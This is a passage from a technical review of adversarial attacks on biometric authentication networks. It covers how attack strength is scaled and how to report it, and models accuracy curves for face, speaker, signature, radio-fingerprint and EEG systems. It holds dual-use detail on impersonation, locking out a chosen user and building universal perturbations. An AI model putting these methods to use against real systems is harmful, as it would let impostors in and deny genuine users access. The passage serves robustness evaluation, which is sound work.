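The attacker tried to pass one processor off as another without triggering an alert for low-confidence matches. Under the L∞ limit, no attempts succeeded at ε = 0.1, but at least 90% succeeded on every processor at ε = 1.5. Under the L2 limit, almost none avoided triggering the alert even at ε = 3.0, and Ma, Meng and colleagues conclude that the alert detects L2 attacks almost perfectly.

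Their own scaling contradicts this. If no feature changes by more than ε · sⱼ, the L2 norm of the total change cannot exceed ε · ‖s‖₂, which is the L2 limit. The L2 limit therefore allows every perturbation that the L∞ limit allows at the same ε, including the ones that beat the alert, so the L2 search must have missed them. On one processor, the share of samples misidentified under the L2 attack fell from 48% to 35% when ε doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, although a larger limit can only add options for the attacker.

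The size of ε also depends on which data the standard deviation is computed from. Ma, Meng and colleagues describe ε = 1 as the size of natural measurement fluctuations, but their training data covers all three processors. If a feature averages 0.40 on one processor and 0.60 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each, its standard deviation over both is about 0.10. Setting ε = 1 then permits a change five times the normal variation on either processor, or half the gap between them. For authentication, the standard deviation within one user or device is the better unit.

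*PAT* (2024), a study of networks that classify brain recordings (EEG), set ε at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 times the standard deviation of each channel. For a channel that averages zero, the standard deviation equals the RMS, so the PSR is at most −40, −30 and −26 dB, respectively. These ε values are not directly comparable with the quantum study's, because *PAT* used the variation within one recording and the quantum study used the variation between recordings.

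Another measure divides each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) uses it to detect changes to features that normally vary little. However, the total grows with the number of features, so moving all 1,468 quantum features by 0.1 standard deviations gives 147, while moving one feature by 3 standard deviations gives only 3.

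A percentage is even harder to interpret, because it has no physical meaning unless the study defines 100%. Suppose a signature tablet records pen pressure from 0 to 1,000, and one user's pressure averages 600 with a standard deviation of 40. An attack with "5% intensity" could change a reading by 50 units (5% of the range), 30 units (5% of the average) or 2 units (5% of the standard deviation). It could also mean that the attacker changed 5% of the features by an unstated amount. If the percentage refers to a range set by the smallest and largest values in the data, one extreme reading makes the perturbation larger for every user.

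### Steps as a second measure of strength

With k steps of size α from the clean input, an attack's real L∞ budget is the smaller of ε and kα.

| Source | ε | Steps | Step size | kα |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoudifar | 0.010 | 7 | ε/7 | ε |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.01 | up to 20 | 0.0005 | ε |
| Park and Kim | 0.0002 | 20 | ε/20 | ε |
| *FDeID-Toolbox* | 8/255 | 20 | 2/255 | 5ε |

When kα equals ε, a value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If one of seven steps goes in the opposite direction, the value ends at 5/7 of ε. If five of twenty do, it ends at half of ε. This probably explains much of the difference between FGSM and repeated FGSM in Park and Kim's tests. With a random start, as in *FDeID-Toolbox*, the input can be up to ε from the original before the first step.

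Bai and colleagues added steps at a fixed step size. This increases the largest perturbation the attack can reach until kα equals ε, and it also gives the search more chances to correct its direction. A plot of error against steps mixes the two effects unless kα is at least ε at every point. To study the search alone, a tester can hold ε fixed and shrink α as k grows, for example with α = 5ε/k, which matches the toolbox's defaults.

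Some attacks also stop early. Wang and colleagues' attack ends as soon as the system accepts the impostor, so many of their altered recordings probably use less than the full ε. For such attacks, the size of the finished perturbations is worth reporting alongside ε.

### Limits for signals nobody looks at

Image studies often justify their choice of ε by what a person can see. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to signals plotted over time. It restricts perturbations to high frequencies because slow changes, such as square waves, are easier to see. That restriction makes sense if a doctor will read the trace. If only software receives it, a high-frequency perturbation may be easier to catch, since a simple filter can isolate it.

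People also have trouble spotting altered values in tables of measurements. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives more weight to changes in the features an expert would check, because features are not interchangeable like pixels and spotting an altered record takes expert knowledge. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) instead uses a test of whether the altered record still fits the statistical patterns of the dataset. FGSM can fail this test at a small ε by breaking the usual relation between two features. For time series, *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) limits the change in the signal's statistical features.

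These criteria are more useful than visibility when an automatic check, rather than a person, might expose the attacker. Ma, Meng and colleagues suggest that changes of one standard deviation or more would probably be conspicuous to anyone monitoring the raw curves. This is doubtful for a single feature, because about a third of normally distributed measurements lie at least that far from the average. A coordinated shift across hundreds of features would be much easier to notice.

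The sensor also limits which perturbations can reach the network. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which tests a network for aligning parts of a particle accelerator, models the noise from electronic readout and digitisation separately for each channel. If a digitiser records only whole units, most changes of 0.1 units disappear before they reach the network. An attack computed after normalisation may also be impossible in the real signal, according to the same paper. For example, if the software subtracts the average from each stretch of signal, every genuine input averages zero. Adding 0.1 to every value after that step creates an input that no sensor reading could produce.

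Similarity to the original signal is sometimes irrelevant. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) considers an EEG login system whose only input is how strongly the channels vary together. The forged recording need not resemble the victim's, or come from any enrolled user, as long as those summary numbers match the victim's. Unless something else inspects the raw signal, limiting changes to it to a small ε would restrict the tester without reflecting any restriction on the attacker.

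In behaviour-based authentication, the attacker's physical abilities may limit which perturbations are possible. *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (2024) notes that an attacker has to reproduce the computed gait or mouse movement in practice. A perturbation of a tenth of a standard deviation poses little threat if nobody can move that precisely, unless malware can insert the data directly.

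### What a report must state

The same perturbation can also have different effects depending on where it enters the pipeline. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* scored the same altered photographs in two ways. When the researchers shrank each whole photograph to the network's input size, 54.8% escaped recognition. When they detected, aligned and cropped the faces, as a deployed system would, only 24.4% escaped. Most of this drop came from resampling the pixels on a different grid. Mahmoudifar avoids it by altering the aligned crop, but the ε of 0.010 then applies to the crop and not to the photograph a user would submit. Likewise, Wang and colleagues' limit applies to the digital recording. When they play it aloud, the microphone also picks up the effects of the loudspeaker and the room.

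*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a checklist that calls for a precise threat model and all of the attack's settings. For an attack without a fixed limit, it recommends reporting the size of the changes instead of the success rate. For an attack with a limit, a reader needs at least:

- the norm, and whether ε limits the largest change or an average
- the scale, meaning the lowest and highest valid values, or the standard deviations and the data they come from
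- ε on that scale, with a conversion to grey levels, decibels or physical units
- the number of steps, the step size, the starting point and any rule for stopping early
- the point in the pipeline where the attacker adds the change.

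## How accuracy falls as attack strength grows

Accuracy measured under attack holds only for the ε used in the test. To cover a range of attackers, testers attack the same system at several strengths and plot accuracy or error against ε. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, calls this plot a security evaluation curve. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) proposes measuring the loss of performance during system design, and lists biometric authentication among the applications that need it.

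*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines the ideal curve as the share of inputs, at each ε, that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less. This share can never rise as ε grows. Real attacks only estimate the curve, and because they can miss perturbations that cause errors, measured accuracy is at or above the ideal value.

A tester can draw the curve of accuracy against attack strength ε in two ways. The first is to run PGD once for each ε, counting an input as broken at every larger ε once any run has broken it. The second is to use an attack such as DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters each decision, so one run gives the whole curve. Suppose the smallest changes for five inputs are 0.002, 0.004, 0.005, 0.009 and 0.012. Accuracy at ε = 0.006 is then 40%, because two of the five inputs need a larger change.

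### Deriving the curve

A simple model explains the usual shape of the accuracy curve. Suppose a verification system's scores for genuine attempts are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an attack of strength ε lowers every score by κε, where κ is the score lost per unit of ε. For a linear score under an L∞ limit, κ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The system refuses an attempt with clean score s if s − κε is below the threshold τ, which is the same as s being below τ + κε. In other words, the attack has the same effect as raising the threshold by κε. The share of a normal distribution below a given point is Φ(z), where z is the point's distance from the mean in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives

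FRR(ε) = Φ((τ − μ + κε) / σ)

The table uses μ = 0.6, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.3.

| Score lost (κε) | z | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | −1.33 | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | −0.67 | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 90.9% |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 97.7% |

Weak attacks do little damage because few genuine scores lie just above the threshold. The first 0.1 of lost score adds 7 percentage points to the false rejection rate (FRR). As the loss grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the middle of the distribution, where most scores lie, falls below the threshold, and each additional 0.1 adds about 25 points. Beyond 0.4, few genuine attempts are still accepted, so accuracy on them is close to zero and the curve flattens again.

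Half of the genuine attempts fail when κε equals μ − τ, so the halfway strength is (μ − τ)/κ, which does not depend on σ. Cutting σ from 0.15 to 0.10 and changing nothing else would lower the clean FRR from 2.3% to 0.1%, but the FRR would still reach 50% at κε = 0.3 and then climb faster, to 99.9% at 0.6. A system can therefore make far fewer errors on clean inputs and still be unable to withstand a stronger attack.

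Random noise widens the score distribution without changing its mean. Noise that shifts scores with a standard deviation of 0.15 would increase the distribution's total standard deviation to 0.21 and the FRR to about 8%. In this model, no amount of noise can raise the FRR above 50%.

The same reasoning applies to impostors, with the attack raising their scores. If impostor scores have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, then

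FAR(ε) = Φ((μᵢ − τ + κε) / σᵢ)

For identification, the score minus the threshold becomes the true user's lead over the strongest rival.

The weakest assumption is that every input's score falls by the same amount at a given ε. If κ averages 1 but varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of attacked scores at ε = 0.6 is √(0.15² + 0.18²), or 0.23, and the FRR is 90% instead of 97.7%. Variation in κ makes little difference at small ε but makes the last part of the curve more gradual, because some inputs need a much larger ε before the model rejects them.

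A measured curve can also level off well above zero accuracy. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) recommends increasing the perturbation until accuracy reaches zero, and warns that if it never does, the attack may be failing to find good adversarial examples. Attacking only some of the attempts can have the same effect. If half of the attempts come from impostors and the tester attacks only the genuine half, overall accuracy cannot fall much below 50%.

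### A face system at five strengths

Mahmoudifar's face experiment provides enough numbers to test the derived curve. It used photographs of 500 people from VGGFace2, a large collection of face images, divided into three groups with no overlap. It used 75 people to set the threshold and another 76 for the test pairs. The remaining 349 were reserved for training but not used, because the network was already trained. The system was right on 91.7% of the 3,789 clean test pairs. The network was originally trained on VGGFace2 too, so its training data may have included some of the test faces. If so, new users could have smaller margins than the test suggests.

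Accuracy on the 400 attacked pairs starts at 100%, not 91.7%, because the system classified all of them correctly before the attack. The table compares the results for seven-step PGD with the rates that the normal model predicts.

| ε | Accuracy | Genuine pairs refused | Predicted | Impostor pairs accepted | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 90.5% | 7.5% | 7% | 11.5% | 12% |
| 0.004 | 75.5% | 16.5% | 16% | 32.5% | 31% |
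| 0.006 | 58.5% | 27.5% | 28% | 55.5% | 54% |
| 0.008 | 44.5% | 39.0% | 42% | 72.0% | 74% |
| 0.010 | 34.0% | 49.5% | 56% | 82.5% | 88% |

The predictions have to allow for the missing clean errors. If FRR(0) is the clean rate, the share of initially accepted pairs that the attack gets refused is

(FRR(ε) − FRR(0)) / (1 − FRR(0))

The formula for impostors is the same with FAR in place of FRR.

The clean results determine the means and standard deviations of the scores. About 8.3% of genuine scores fell below the threshold of 0.227, and the genuine scores that Mahmoudifar kept averaged 0.607. A normal distribution with a mean of about 0.57 and a standard deviation of about 0.245 fits both figures. For impostor scores, the error rate was also 8.3% and the kept pairs averaged −0.009, which implies a mean of about 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Only κ remains to be fitted to the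 attack results. The predictions use κ = 40 for both genuine and impostor pairs, so each 0.001 of ε moves the score by 0.04.

With that one fitted number, the model comes within two percentage points of all six rates up to ε = 0.006. At ε = 0.010, it overestimates both rates by about six points. With 200 pairs of each kind, chance could produce errors of about three points, so sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The measured rates at ε = 0.010 correspond to a score change of about 0.36, instead of the model's 0.40. This may be because some pairs resist the attack more than others. Another possible reason is that the attack always takes seven steps, so a larger ε means longer steps and less accurate gradients.

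The early plateau is almost absent. Accuracy falls by 9.5 points over the first 0.002 of ε, compared with 17 points over the steepest part of the curve, between 0.004 and 0.006. A clean error rate of 8% means that many scores are close to the threshold before any attack begins. In the fitted distributions, scores at the threshold are 38% as common as scores at the mean, compared with 14% in the worked example, where the clean FRR is 2.3%.

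The last accuracy figure, 34.0%, is below the 50% that random guessing would achieve on a balanced set of pairs. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker pushes every score toward the wrong side of the threshold.

Attacks can be compared by the ε each needs to cause the same error rates. FGSM at ε = 0.010 caused 39.5% of genuine pairs to be refused and 72.0% of impostor pairs to be accepted, almost exactly the rates PGD caused at ε = 0.008. FGSM, the one-step attack, therefore needed an ε about a quarter larger to do the same damage. When both attacks use the same ε, the accuracy gap between them ranges from 1 to 10 points, depending on ε.

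Pairs that the clean system misjudged should stay misjudged under attack. Adding them back gives an FRR of about 54% and a FAR of about 84% across all test pairs at ε = 0.010.

### Why false acceptances rose faster than false rejections

At every strength, more impostor attacks than genuine-pair attacks succeeded. The same κ works for both kinds of pair, so the fit doesn't support the explanation that the network's embeddings are easier to pull together than to push apart. At ε = 0.006, the measured rates imply that the attack lowered genuine scores by about 0.24 and raised impostor scores by about 0.25.

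Impostor and genuine scores have to move different distances to cross the threshold. The average impostor score is about 0.21 below it, and the average genuine score is about 0.34 above it. The halfway strengths are therefore about 0.005 for impostors and 0.0085 for genuine pairs. Impostor scores also vary less, so more of them cross the threshold at about the same ε, which makes their curve steeper. This supports Mahmoudifar's suggestion that wider margins protected the genuine pairs. The estimate assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. A tester who has the attacked scores can check it directly by comparing the average change for the two kinds of pair.

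By the fitted model's estimate, a stricter threshold would reverse the asymmetry. With a threshold of about 0.37, the system would accept 1% of impostors when there is no attack. Under PGD at ε = 0.010, the same threshold would lead it to accept about half of the impostors and refuse about 75% of genuine attempts.

| Threshold | FAR, clean | FAR at ε = 0.010 | FRR at ε = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
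| 0.227 | 8% | 84% | 54% |
| 0.37 (model estimate) | 1% | 52% | 75% |

The second row is rough. The model predicts a clean FRR of 21% at the stricter threshold, while the real system refuses about 18%.

Mahmoudifar considers false acceptances the more serious error, because they let an unauthorised person in. Raising the threshold reduces them, but even at the stricter setting the attack multiplies the FAR by about fifty. A higher threshold also means that more genuine users are refused, with or without an attack.

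### More steps at a fixed limit

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against the perturbation limit and, separately, against the number of steps or queries the attack uses, which indicates how quickly the attack works. The two plots look alike, and the paper calls the number of steps "attack strength", so readers have to check what the horizontal axis measures.

Bai and colleagues' voice experiment is of the second kind. They tested four speaker verification networks on 4,000 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech taken from YouTube. The table shows their equal error rates under momentum FGSM, with ε fixed at 30 and the step size at 1.

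| Network | Clean | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.25% | 12.90% | 46.40% | 69.35% | 81.20% |
| CAM++ | 0.85% | 11.00% | 41.80% | 65.20% | 80.35% |
| ResNet | 0.70% | 9.50% | 42.50% | 69.95% | 86.65% |
| SimAMResNet | 0.20% | 7.55% | 34.10% | 57.45% | 79.40% |

The attack needs 30 steps to reach the perturbation limit, so the columns for 5 and 20 steps reflect a growing perturbation. Only the rise after 50 steps comes purely from a better search.

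The results for PGD with an L2 limit show the effect of the search more clearly. The limit was 6,400 and the step size 500, so the attack could reach the limit after 13 steps. ECAPA-TDNN's error rate still rose from 56.25% after 20 steps to 75.75% after 50 and 81.70% after 100, then stayed level at 81.50% after 200.

An equal error rate above 50% looks odd, since a system that ignored the recordings and guessed would score 50%. For normally distributed scores,

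EER = Φ(−(μ − μᵢ) / (σ + σᵢ))

where μ and σ describe the genuine scores, and μᵢ and σᵢ the impostor scores. If the two means are equal, the EER is 50%, and it rises above that once the impostor mean is the higher one. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.1 and stay the same under attack. ECAPA-TDNN's clean EER of 1.25% then corresponds to genuine speakers scoring 0.45 higher than impostors. An EER of 81.20% corresponds to impostors scoring 0.18 higher than genuine speakers.

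Bai and colleagues describe all their white-box attacks as attempts at impersonation, which helps explain this result. Two recordings of the same person differ in background, microphone and mood, so their similarity is well below 1. An attacker who directly adjusts an impostor's recording to match the enrolled one can produce a closer match than the real speaker would. Accepting low scores instead of high ones would not fix the system, because it would then reject genuine speakers and accept impostors whose recordings had not been altered.

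Park and Kim found a different pattern. At ε = 0.0002, every attack they used raised the EER of three speaker networks from 0.01–6.38% to 40–44%. They wanted to protect people's voices from misuse by making speakers unrecognisable. An EER just below 50% fits that purpose, because it means genuine scores had become almost indistinguishable from impostor scores without falling below them. They tested only one ε, so their results do not show whether a stronger attack would have pushed the EER past 50%.

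The attack also broke SimAMResNet, the network with the lowest clean EER in Bai and colleagues' test. Its clean EER was less than a sixth of ECAPA-TDNN's, and it stayed somewhat lower at each step count in the table, but the gap was less than two percentage points after 200 steps. ResNet had the second-lowest clean EER and ended with the highest. The derived curve predicts this pattern if the better networks have low clean error mainly because their scores are less spread out, but the published error rates alone are not enough to establish that.

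The EER also understates how early the systems became unusable. Bai and colleagues report the minimum detection cost, which is the lowest weighted sum of false acceptances and false rejections over all thresholds. A value of 1 normally means that no threshold does better than a fixed answer, such as refusing everybody. For ECAPA-TDNN, this cost was 0.101 without an attack and 0.996 after only five steps, when the EER was still 12.90%. The usual weights penalize false acceptances heavily, so a few very high-scoring impostors are enough to push the minimum cost close to 1. A bank that can tolerate almost no false acceptances would therefore find the system useless long before the EER approached 50%.

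### Radio signals and random noise

Ma and colleagues trained three types of network on radio signals from ten transmitters, using 36,000 packets from each. The transmitters use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard for small connected devices. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack at −30 dB cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, about half the accuracy of random guessing. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect.

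Imitating one chosen device took more power.

| Perturbation relative to signal | Packets attributed to the chosen device |
|---|---|
| −30 dB | 21.3% |
| −25 dB | 71.6% |
| −5 dB | 98.9% |

These rates slightly overstate the attack's success because Ma and colleagues' formula counts every packet that the network attributes to the chosen device, including packets that really came from it. If each device supplied a tenth of the test packets, the rate was already about 10% before the attack. The 21.3% at −30 dB would then mean that only about 13% of the other devices' packets were misattributed to the chosen device. The correction hardly matters at −5 dB.

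A decibel scale also changes the shape of the curve, because equal steps along the axis multiply the attack strength by equal factors. In the worked example, the FRR is 50% when the attack lowers the score by 0.3. Weakening the attack by 6 dB halves that loss and reduces the FRR to 16%, while strengthening it by 6 dB doubles the loss and raises the FRR to 98%. At 20 dB below the original strength, the FRR is 3.6%, and all weaker attacks give rates between that and the clean rate of 2.3%. A long plateau is not evidence of a robust system, because a decibel axis has no lower limit and can stretch this small range of rates to any length.

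The published figures for the untargeted attack are inconsistent. Ma and colleagues report that success rises with perturbation power, and that PGD misled the convolutional network on 96.2% of packets at −54 dB. But an accuracy of 5.2% at −30 dB means a success rate of 94.8%, which is lower even though the perturbation has about 16 times the amplitude. A more powerful attack should succeed at least as often, so either the two figures come from different test conditions, one of them is wrong, or the search failed on some packets at the higher power.

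An earlier version of the study, *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), does not have this problem. It used a smaller convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 98.4%. PGD misled the network on 94.6% of packets at −40 dB and reduced accuracy to 1.4% at −35 dB, so success rose with power as expected. The impersonation attack succeeded on 36.1% of packets at −30 dB and 93.2% at −25 dB. In both studies, accuracy has collapsed by −30 dB, but the strength at which the collapse starts is much less certain. If the −54 dB figure is right, a perturbation with 0.2% of the signal's amplitude is enough to start it in the newer network.

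The 2023 tests also show that the curve depends on signal quality. With the perturbation fixed at −40 dB, FGSM misled one of the recurrent networks on 39.6% of packets when the signal was 50 dB above the background noise, and on 87.7% when it was 32 dB above. At 32 dB, the added noise had about two and a half times the amplitude of the perturbation, but it seldom changed a decision on its own. It probably reduces the margin the attacker has to overcome. The original recordings, made in a quiet office, were about 70 dB above the noise, so a curve measured on such recordings is likely to understate the damage to a system that works with weaker signals.

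### One perturbation for every input

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools the model on most inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such changes exist for image classifiers, can be almost invisible, and often work on other networks too.

Ma and colleagues computed theirs as follows:

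1. Start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Add the current perturbation to the next training packet.
3. If the network still gives its original answer, use DeepFool to find the small extra change that would alter it, and add this to the perturbation.
4. Keep the total within ε.
5. Go through the packets repeatedly until the perturbation fools the network often enough or the attack reaches its limit on repetitions.

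A radio attacker can prepare a universal perturbation in advance and then only needs to align it with the packet. With FGSM or PGD, the attacker would have to receive a packet, compute a perturbation for it and transmit that perturbation before the packet ended, which Ma and colleagues consider impractical. Each LoRa packet opens with eight identical signal patterns. In their simulation of a real-time attack, the attacker used the first two for timing and perturbed the rest. This was less effective than perturbing the whole packet, but using more power largely compensated.

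A universal perturbation is more convenient than perturbations computed for each packet, but somewhat less effective, because the same change has to suit every packet. At −40 dB, an attacker with full knowledge of the network misled the two recurrent networks on about 80% and 60% of packets using a universal perturbation, and on nearly 100% for both using perturbations computed for each packet.

As the power rose further, the universal perturbation's success rate levelled off at 90% because the network eventually attributed every packet to the same device. The test used ten devices equally, so the tenth of the packets that really came from that device were still classified correctly. An attack that makes the network attribute every input to one of N equally common users can cause an error rate of at most 1 − 1/N, which is 50% for two users and 99% for a hundred. If the users are not equally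 common, the maximum is one minus that user's share of the inputs.

Research on image classifiers supports this explanation. *FG-UAP* (2022) found that universal perturbations send most images to a few classes, even when the attacker has not chosen a target. The most frequent class was the one the network assigned to the perturbation alone. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) measured entropy, or uncertainty, in each layer of several networks. Entropy dropped sharply when a universal perturbation was present, which suggests that the network's earlier layers determine its answer. The paper concludes that the perturbation has dominant features that override those of the original image. When the perturbation is strong enough, the network in effect classifies the perturbation, which is the same for every input, and so gives every input the same answer.

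When the error rate reaches its 90% ceiling, the attack fully succeeds as impersonation, because any transmitter that uses the perturbation passes as the favoured device. Every attacker then gains any special privileges that device has, so the error ceiling does not limit the harm.

The ceiling is also an exception to the rule that a curve stuck above zero accuracy suggests a failed attack. More steps or more power would not lower accuracy below 10%, because a single dominant perturbation can do no more. A tester can distinguish the two cases by checking the network's predictions. If the network assigns every packet to the same device, the attack has reached its ceiling, whereas after a failed search the network would still correctly identify many packets from all ten devices.

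## How one attacked user loses access

An attacker who wants to lock out one person has no reason to touch anybody else's inputs. The victim can then lose all access while the system's average accuracy hardly moves. If aᵢ is the accuracy for user i, and wᵢ is that user's share of all attempts, then

system accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Attacking a single user lowers this sum by the user's share times the drop in that user's own accuracy, so overall accuracy can't fall by more than that share. With 13 equally represented users, refusing one of them every time lowers overall accuracy by at most 7.7 percentage points.

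| Equally represented users | Points lost when the system always refuses one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 13 | 7.7 |
| 22 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

If half of the test attempts come from impostors, these losses halve, to 3.8 points for 13 users. In a test of 1,000 attempts at 97% accuracy, chance alone gives the result a standard deviation of about half a point. The loss of one user in a hundred is therefore hard to distinguish from chance variation, and the loss of one in a thousand is too small to detect.

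An average is a poor summary of an attack whose victim the attacker chooses, because users no longer run roughly the same small risk, as they do when failures are random. In *Poisoning attack of the training dataset for on-line signature authentication*, Kostyuchenko, Lodonova and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who tamper with a signature network's training data instead of its inputs. They also concluded that changes in overall accuracy do not reveal the attack.

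### A signature system from 2022

Several of the same researchers then tested an attack on one user's inputs in *Adversarial Attacks Impact on the Neural Network Performance and Visual Perception* (Usoltsev, Lodonova et al., 2022). Their dataset contained 2,445 signatures from 22 people, written on a graphics tablet. Every 5 milliseconds the tablet recorded six signals: the pen's position in three dimensions, its pressure and two angles of tilt. Each signature had 700 to 2,500 readings, or about 3.5 to 12.5 seconds of writing.

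A simple network takes a fixed number of inputs, so the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and kept only the first eight frequencies. *Integrated Approach to User Authentication Based on Handwritten Signature*, an earlier description of the group's system by Kostyuchenko, Krivonosov and Shelupanov, explains how this produces 144 features. Each of six signals is represented by its value, velocity and acceleration, and each of those by eight frequencies.

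The network was a perceptron with 144 inputs, one hidden layer of 30 units and one output per enrolled user. The earlier version of the system treated a signature as an intruder's if no output reached its threshold. The 2022 system also had a decision threshold, so a perturbation could lock a user out either by raising another user's output or by pushing the user's own output below the threshold.

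Usoltsev and colleagues ran FGSM on one user's data at "intensities" from 1% to 99%, which correspond to ε from 0.01 to 0.99. They repeated the experiment 100 times and computed the minimum, mean and median. FGSM gives the same result every time for the same network and input, so something else must have varied between runs. They do not say what it was, but it may have been the training or the choice of test signatures.

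They also ran a black-box attack called Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that bring it closer to its goal. The attack is designed for images, so the researchers arranged the 144 features in a 12 by 12 grid and added a network layer to flatten it again. The table gives the average results, where "user accuracy" is the study's term for the attacked user's availability.

| Attack | ε | Attacked user's availability | System accuracy | System FRR |
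|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01 | 99% | 97% | 1.8% |
| FGSM | 0.2 | 63% | 91.5% | 4% |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 9% | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Square Attack | 0.01 | 72% | 92% | 1.6% |
| Square Attack | 0.2 | 0.5% | 87% | 10% |
| Square Attack | 0.4 | 0% | 87% | 10% |

According to the abstract, FGSM cut the user's availability to 50% at 25% intensity. In the body of the paper, availability fell to 0% at about 50% intensity, with system accuracy near 88% and no rise in false acceptances. Square Attack reached 0% availability at a much lower intensity, reported as 3% in the discussion and 4% in the conclusions. An attacker with less information should not need a smaller perturbation, so this result suggests that the white-box attack was too weak.

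### Where the figures disagree

The dataset has 22 users, but the paper explains Square Attack's 10% system FRR by saying that the system has 13. For this attack, 13 users fits the reported FRR better. If the system always refuses one user and wrongly refuses the others 1.8% of the time, the system FRR is 9.4% with 13 users and 6.3% with 22.

The FGSM results don't match a system of either 13 or 22 users who contribute equally. At ε = 0.4, the attacked user's FRR was 92% and the system's was 7.5%, which implies that this user supplied about one in 16 genuine attempts, or 6%. An equal share would be 7.7% with 13 users and 4.5% with 22. Unequal numbers of signatures per user could explain the difference.

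The final accuracy also differs between the abstract, where it falls to 5% as the intensity rises beyond 25%, and the body, where it falls to 0%. The 5% must refer to the attacked user, because system accuracy never fell below 87%. It could be an intermediate value, since interpolating linearly between 9% at ε = 0.4 and 0% at ε = 0.5 gives 5% at about 0.44. It could also be a mean, and the 0% a median. The halfway point does match the abstract, since interpolating between 63% at ε = 0.2 and 9% at ε = 0.4 gives 50% at almost exactly 0.25.

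Other mismatches look like slips:

- The results table gives the attacked user's FRR under Square Attack as 10% at the two higher strengths, but the text gives 100%. With availability at or near zero, 100% must be right.
- The text puts the average loss of system accuracy under FGSM at 13%, although the table shows a fall of 8.6 points. A 13-point loss would require the attacked user to supply at least one attempt in eight. The researchers may have counted down from 100%.
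- The F-score, which combines how many of the user's signatures the system recognises with how often it is right when it names that user, is zero under FGSM at ε = 0.4. It can be zero only if none of the user's attempts succeed, yet 9% did.
- Under Square Attack, system accuracy is "less than 90%" in the discussion, "not less than 90%" in the conclusions and 87% in the table.

The main result holds despite these caveats. One user lost nearly all access while the system as a whole still made the right decision in about 87% or 88% of cases. Under FGSM, that user's availability halved near ε = 0.25. The exact endpoint and the attacked user's exact share are not reliable.

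It is also unclear whether 0.25 is a large change, because the researchers do not give the scale of the features. They redrew an attacked signature and found it almost identical to the original, but they used 16 frequencies and 576 features in that part of the study, so the drawing does not show what the attack did to the 144-feature system.

Usoltsev and colleagues also conclude that an intruder could not use this attack to get in, because false acceptances did not increase. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they altered only the genuine user's signatures, and the false acceptance rate measures how often impostors are accepted. To test for unauthorised access, they would have had to alter impostors' signatures to raise the victim's output.

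### A curve for every user

The signature study covered only one victim, so it cannot show whether other users were equally easy to lock out. Users differ even without an attack. *Improving fingerprint presentation attack detection* (2025) cites the classic "Doddington's zoo" study, which sorted users into four groups by their effect on a system's error rates. Under attack, the differences can be large. *GF-Score* (2026) cites work by Benz and colleagues in which accuracy under attack varied by more than 30 points between the classes of a single classifier.

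*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* describes an EEG login test in which 20 people imagined moving their hands. An attacker with a substitute model got forged recordings accepted 11.4% of the time on average, but the median across victims was 1.5%. No forgery succeeded against ten of the people, while the rate for six others was between 14% and 62%. These are false acceptances, but an average would hide differences between users in lockout rates in the same way. A user's vulnerability depends partly on how close their data are to other users' data.

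To measure per-user availability, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the network and the threshold. For each user, collect genuine attempts that played no part in training, preferably from several days.
2. Attack every attempt at each ε, without moving the threshold.
3. Group the results by user and compute the share of attempts the system accepts, starting at ε = 0.
4. Plot one curve per user, and mark the median and the worst availability at each ε.
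5. For each user, find the halving strength, the smallest ε at which availability is no more than half its clean value.

Measuring each user separately usually takes no more computation than measuring a system-wide curve. Perturbing Ana's recording does not change the decision on Boris's, so a tester who kept the user labels from a system-wide attack can sort its results by user and get the same results as attacking each user separately.

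Suppose that at some ε five users have availabilities of 98%, 97%, 95%, 94% and 6%. The mean is 78%, which is not close to any user's availability. The median of 95% shows that a typical user is barely affected, while the minimum of 6% shows how far an attacker can reduce availability by choosing the most vulnerable user.

### How much a few attempts can show

Per-user figures rest on small samples. For a share p of accepted attempts out of n, the Wilson confidence interval is

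(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1.

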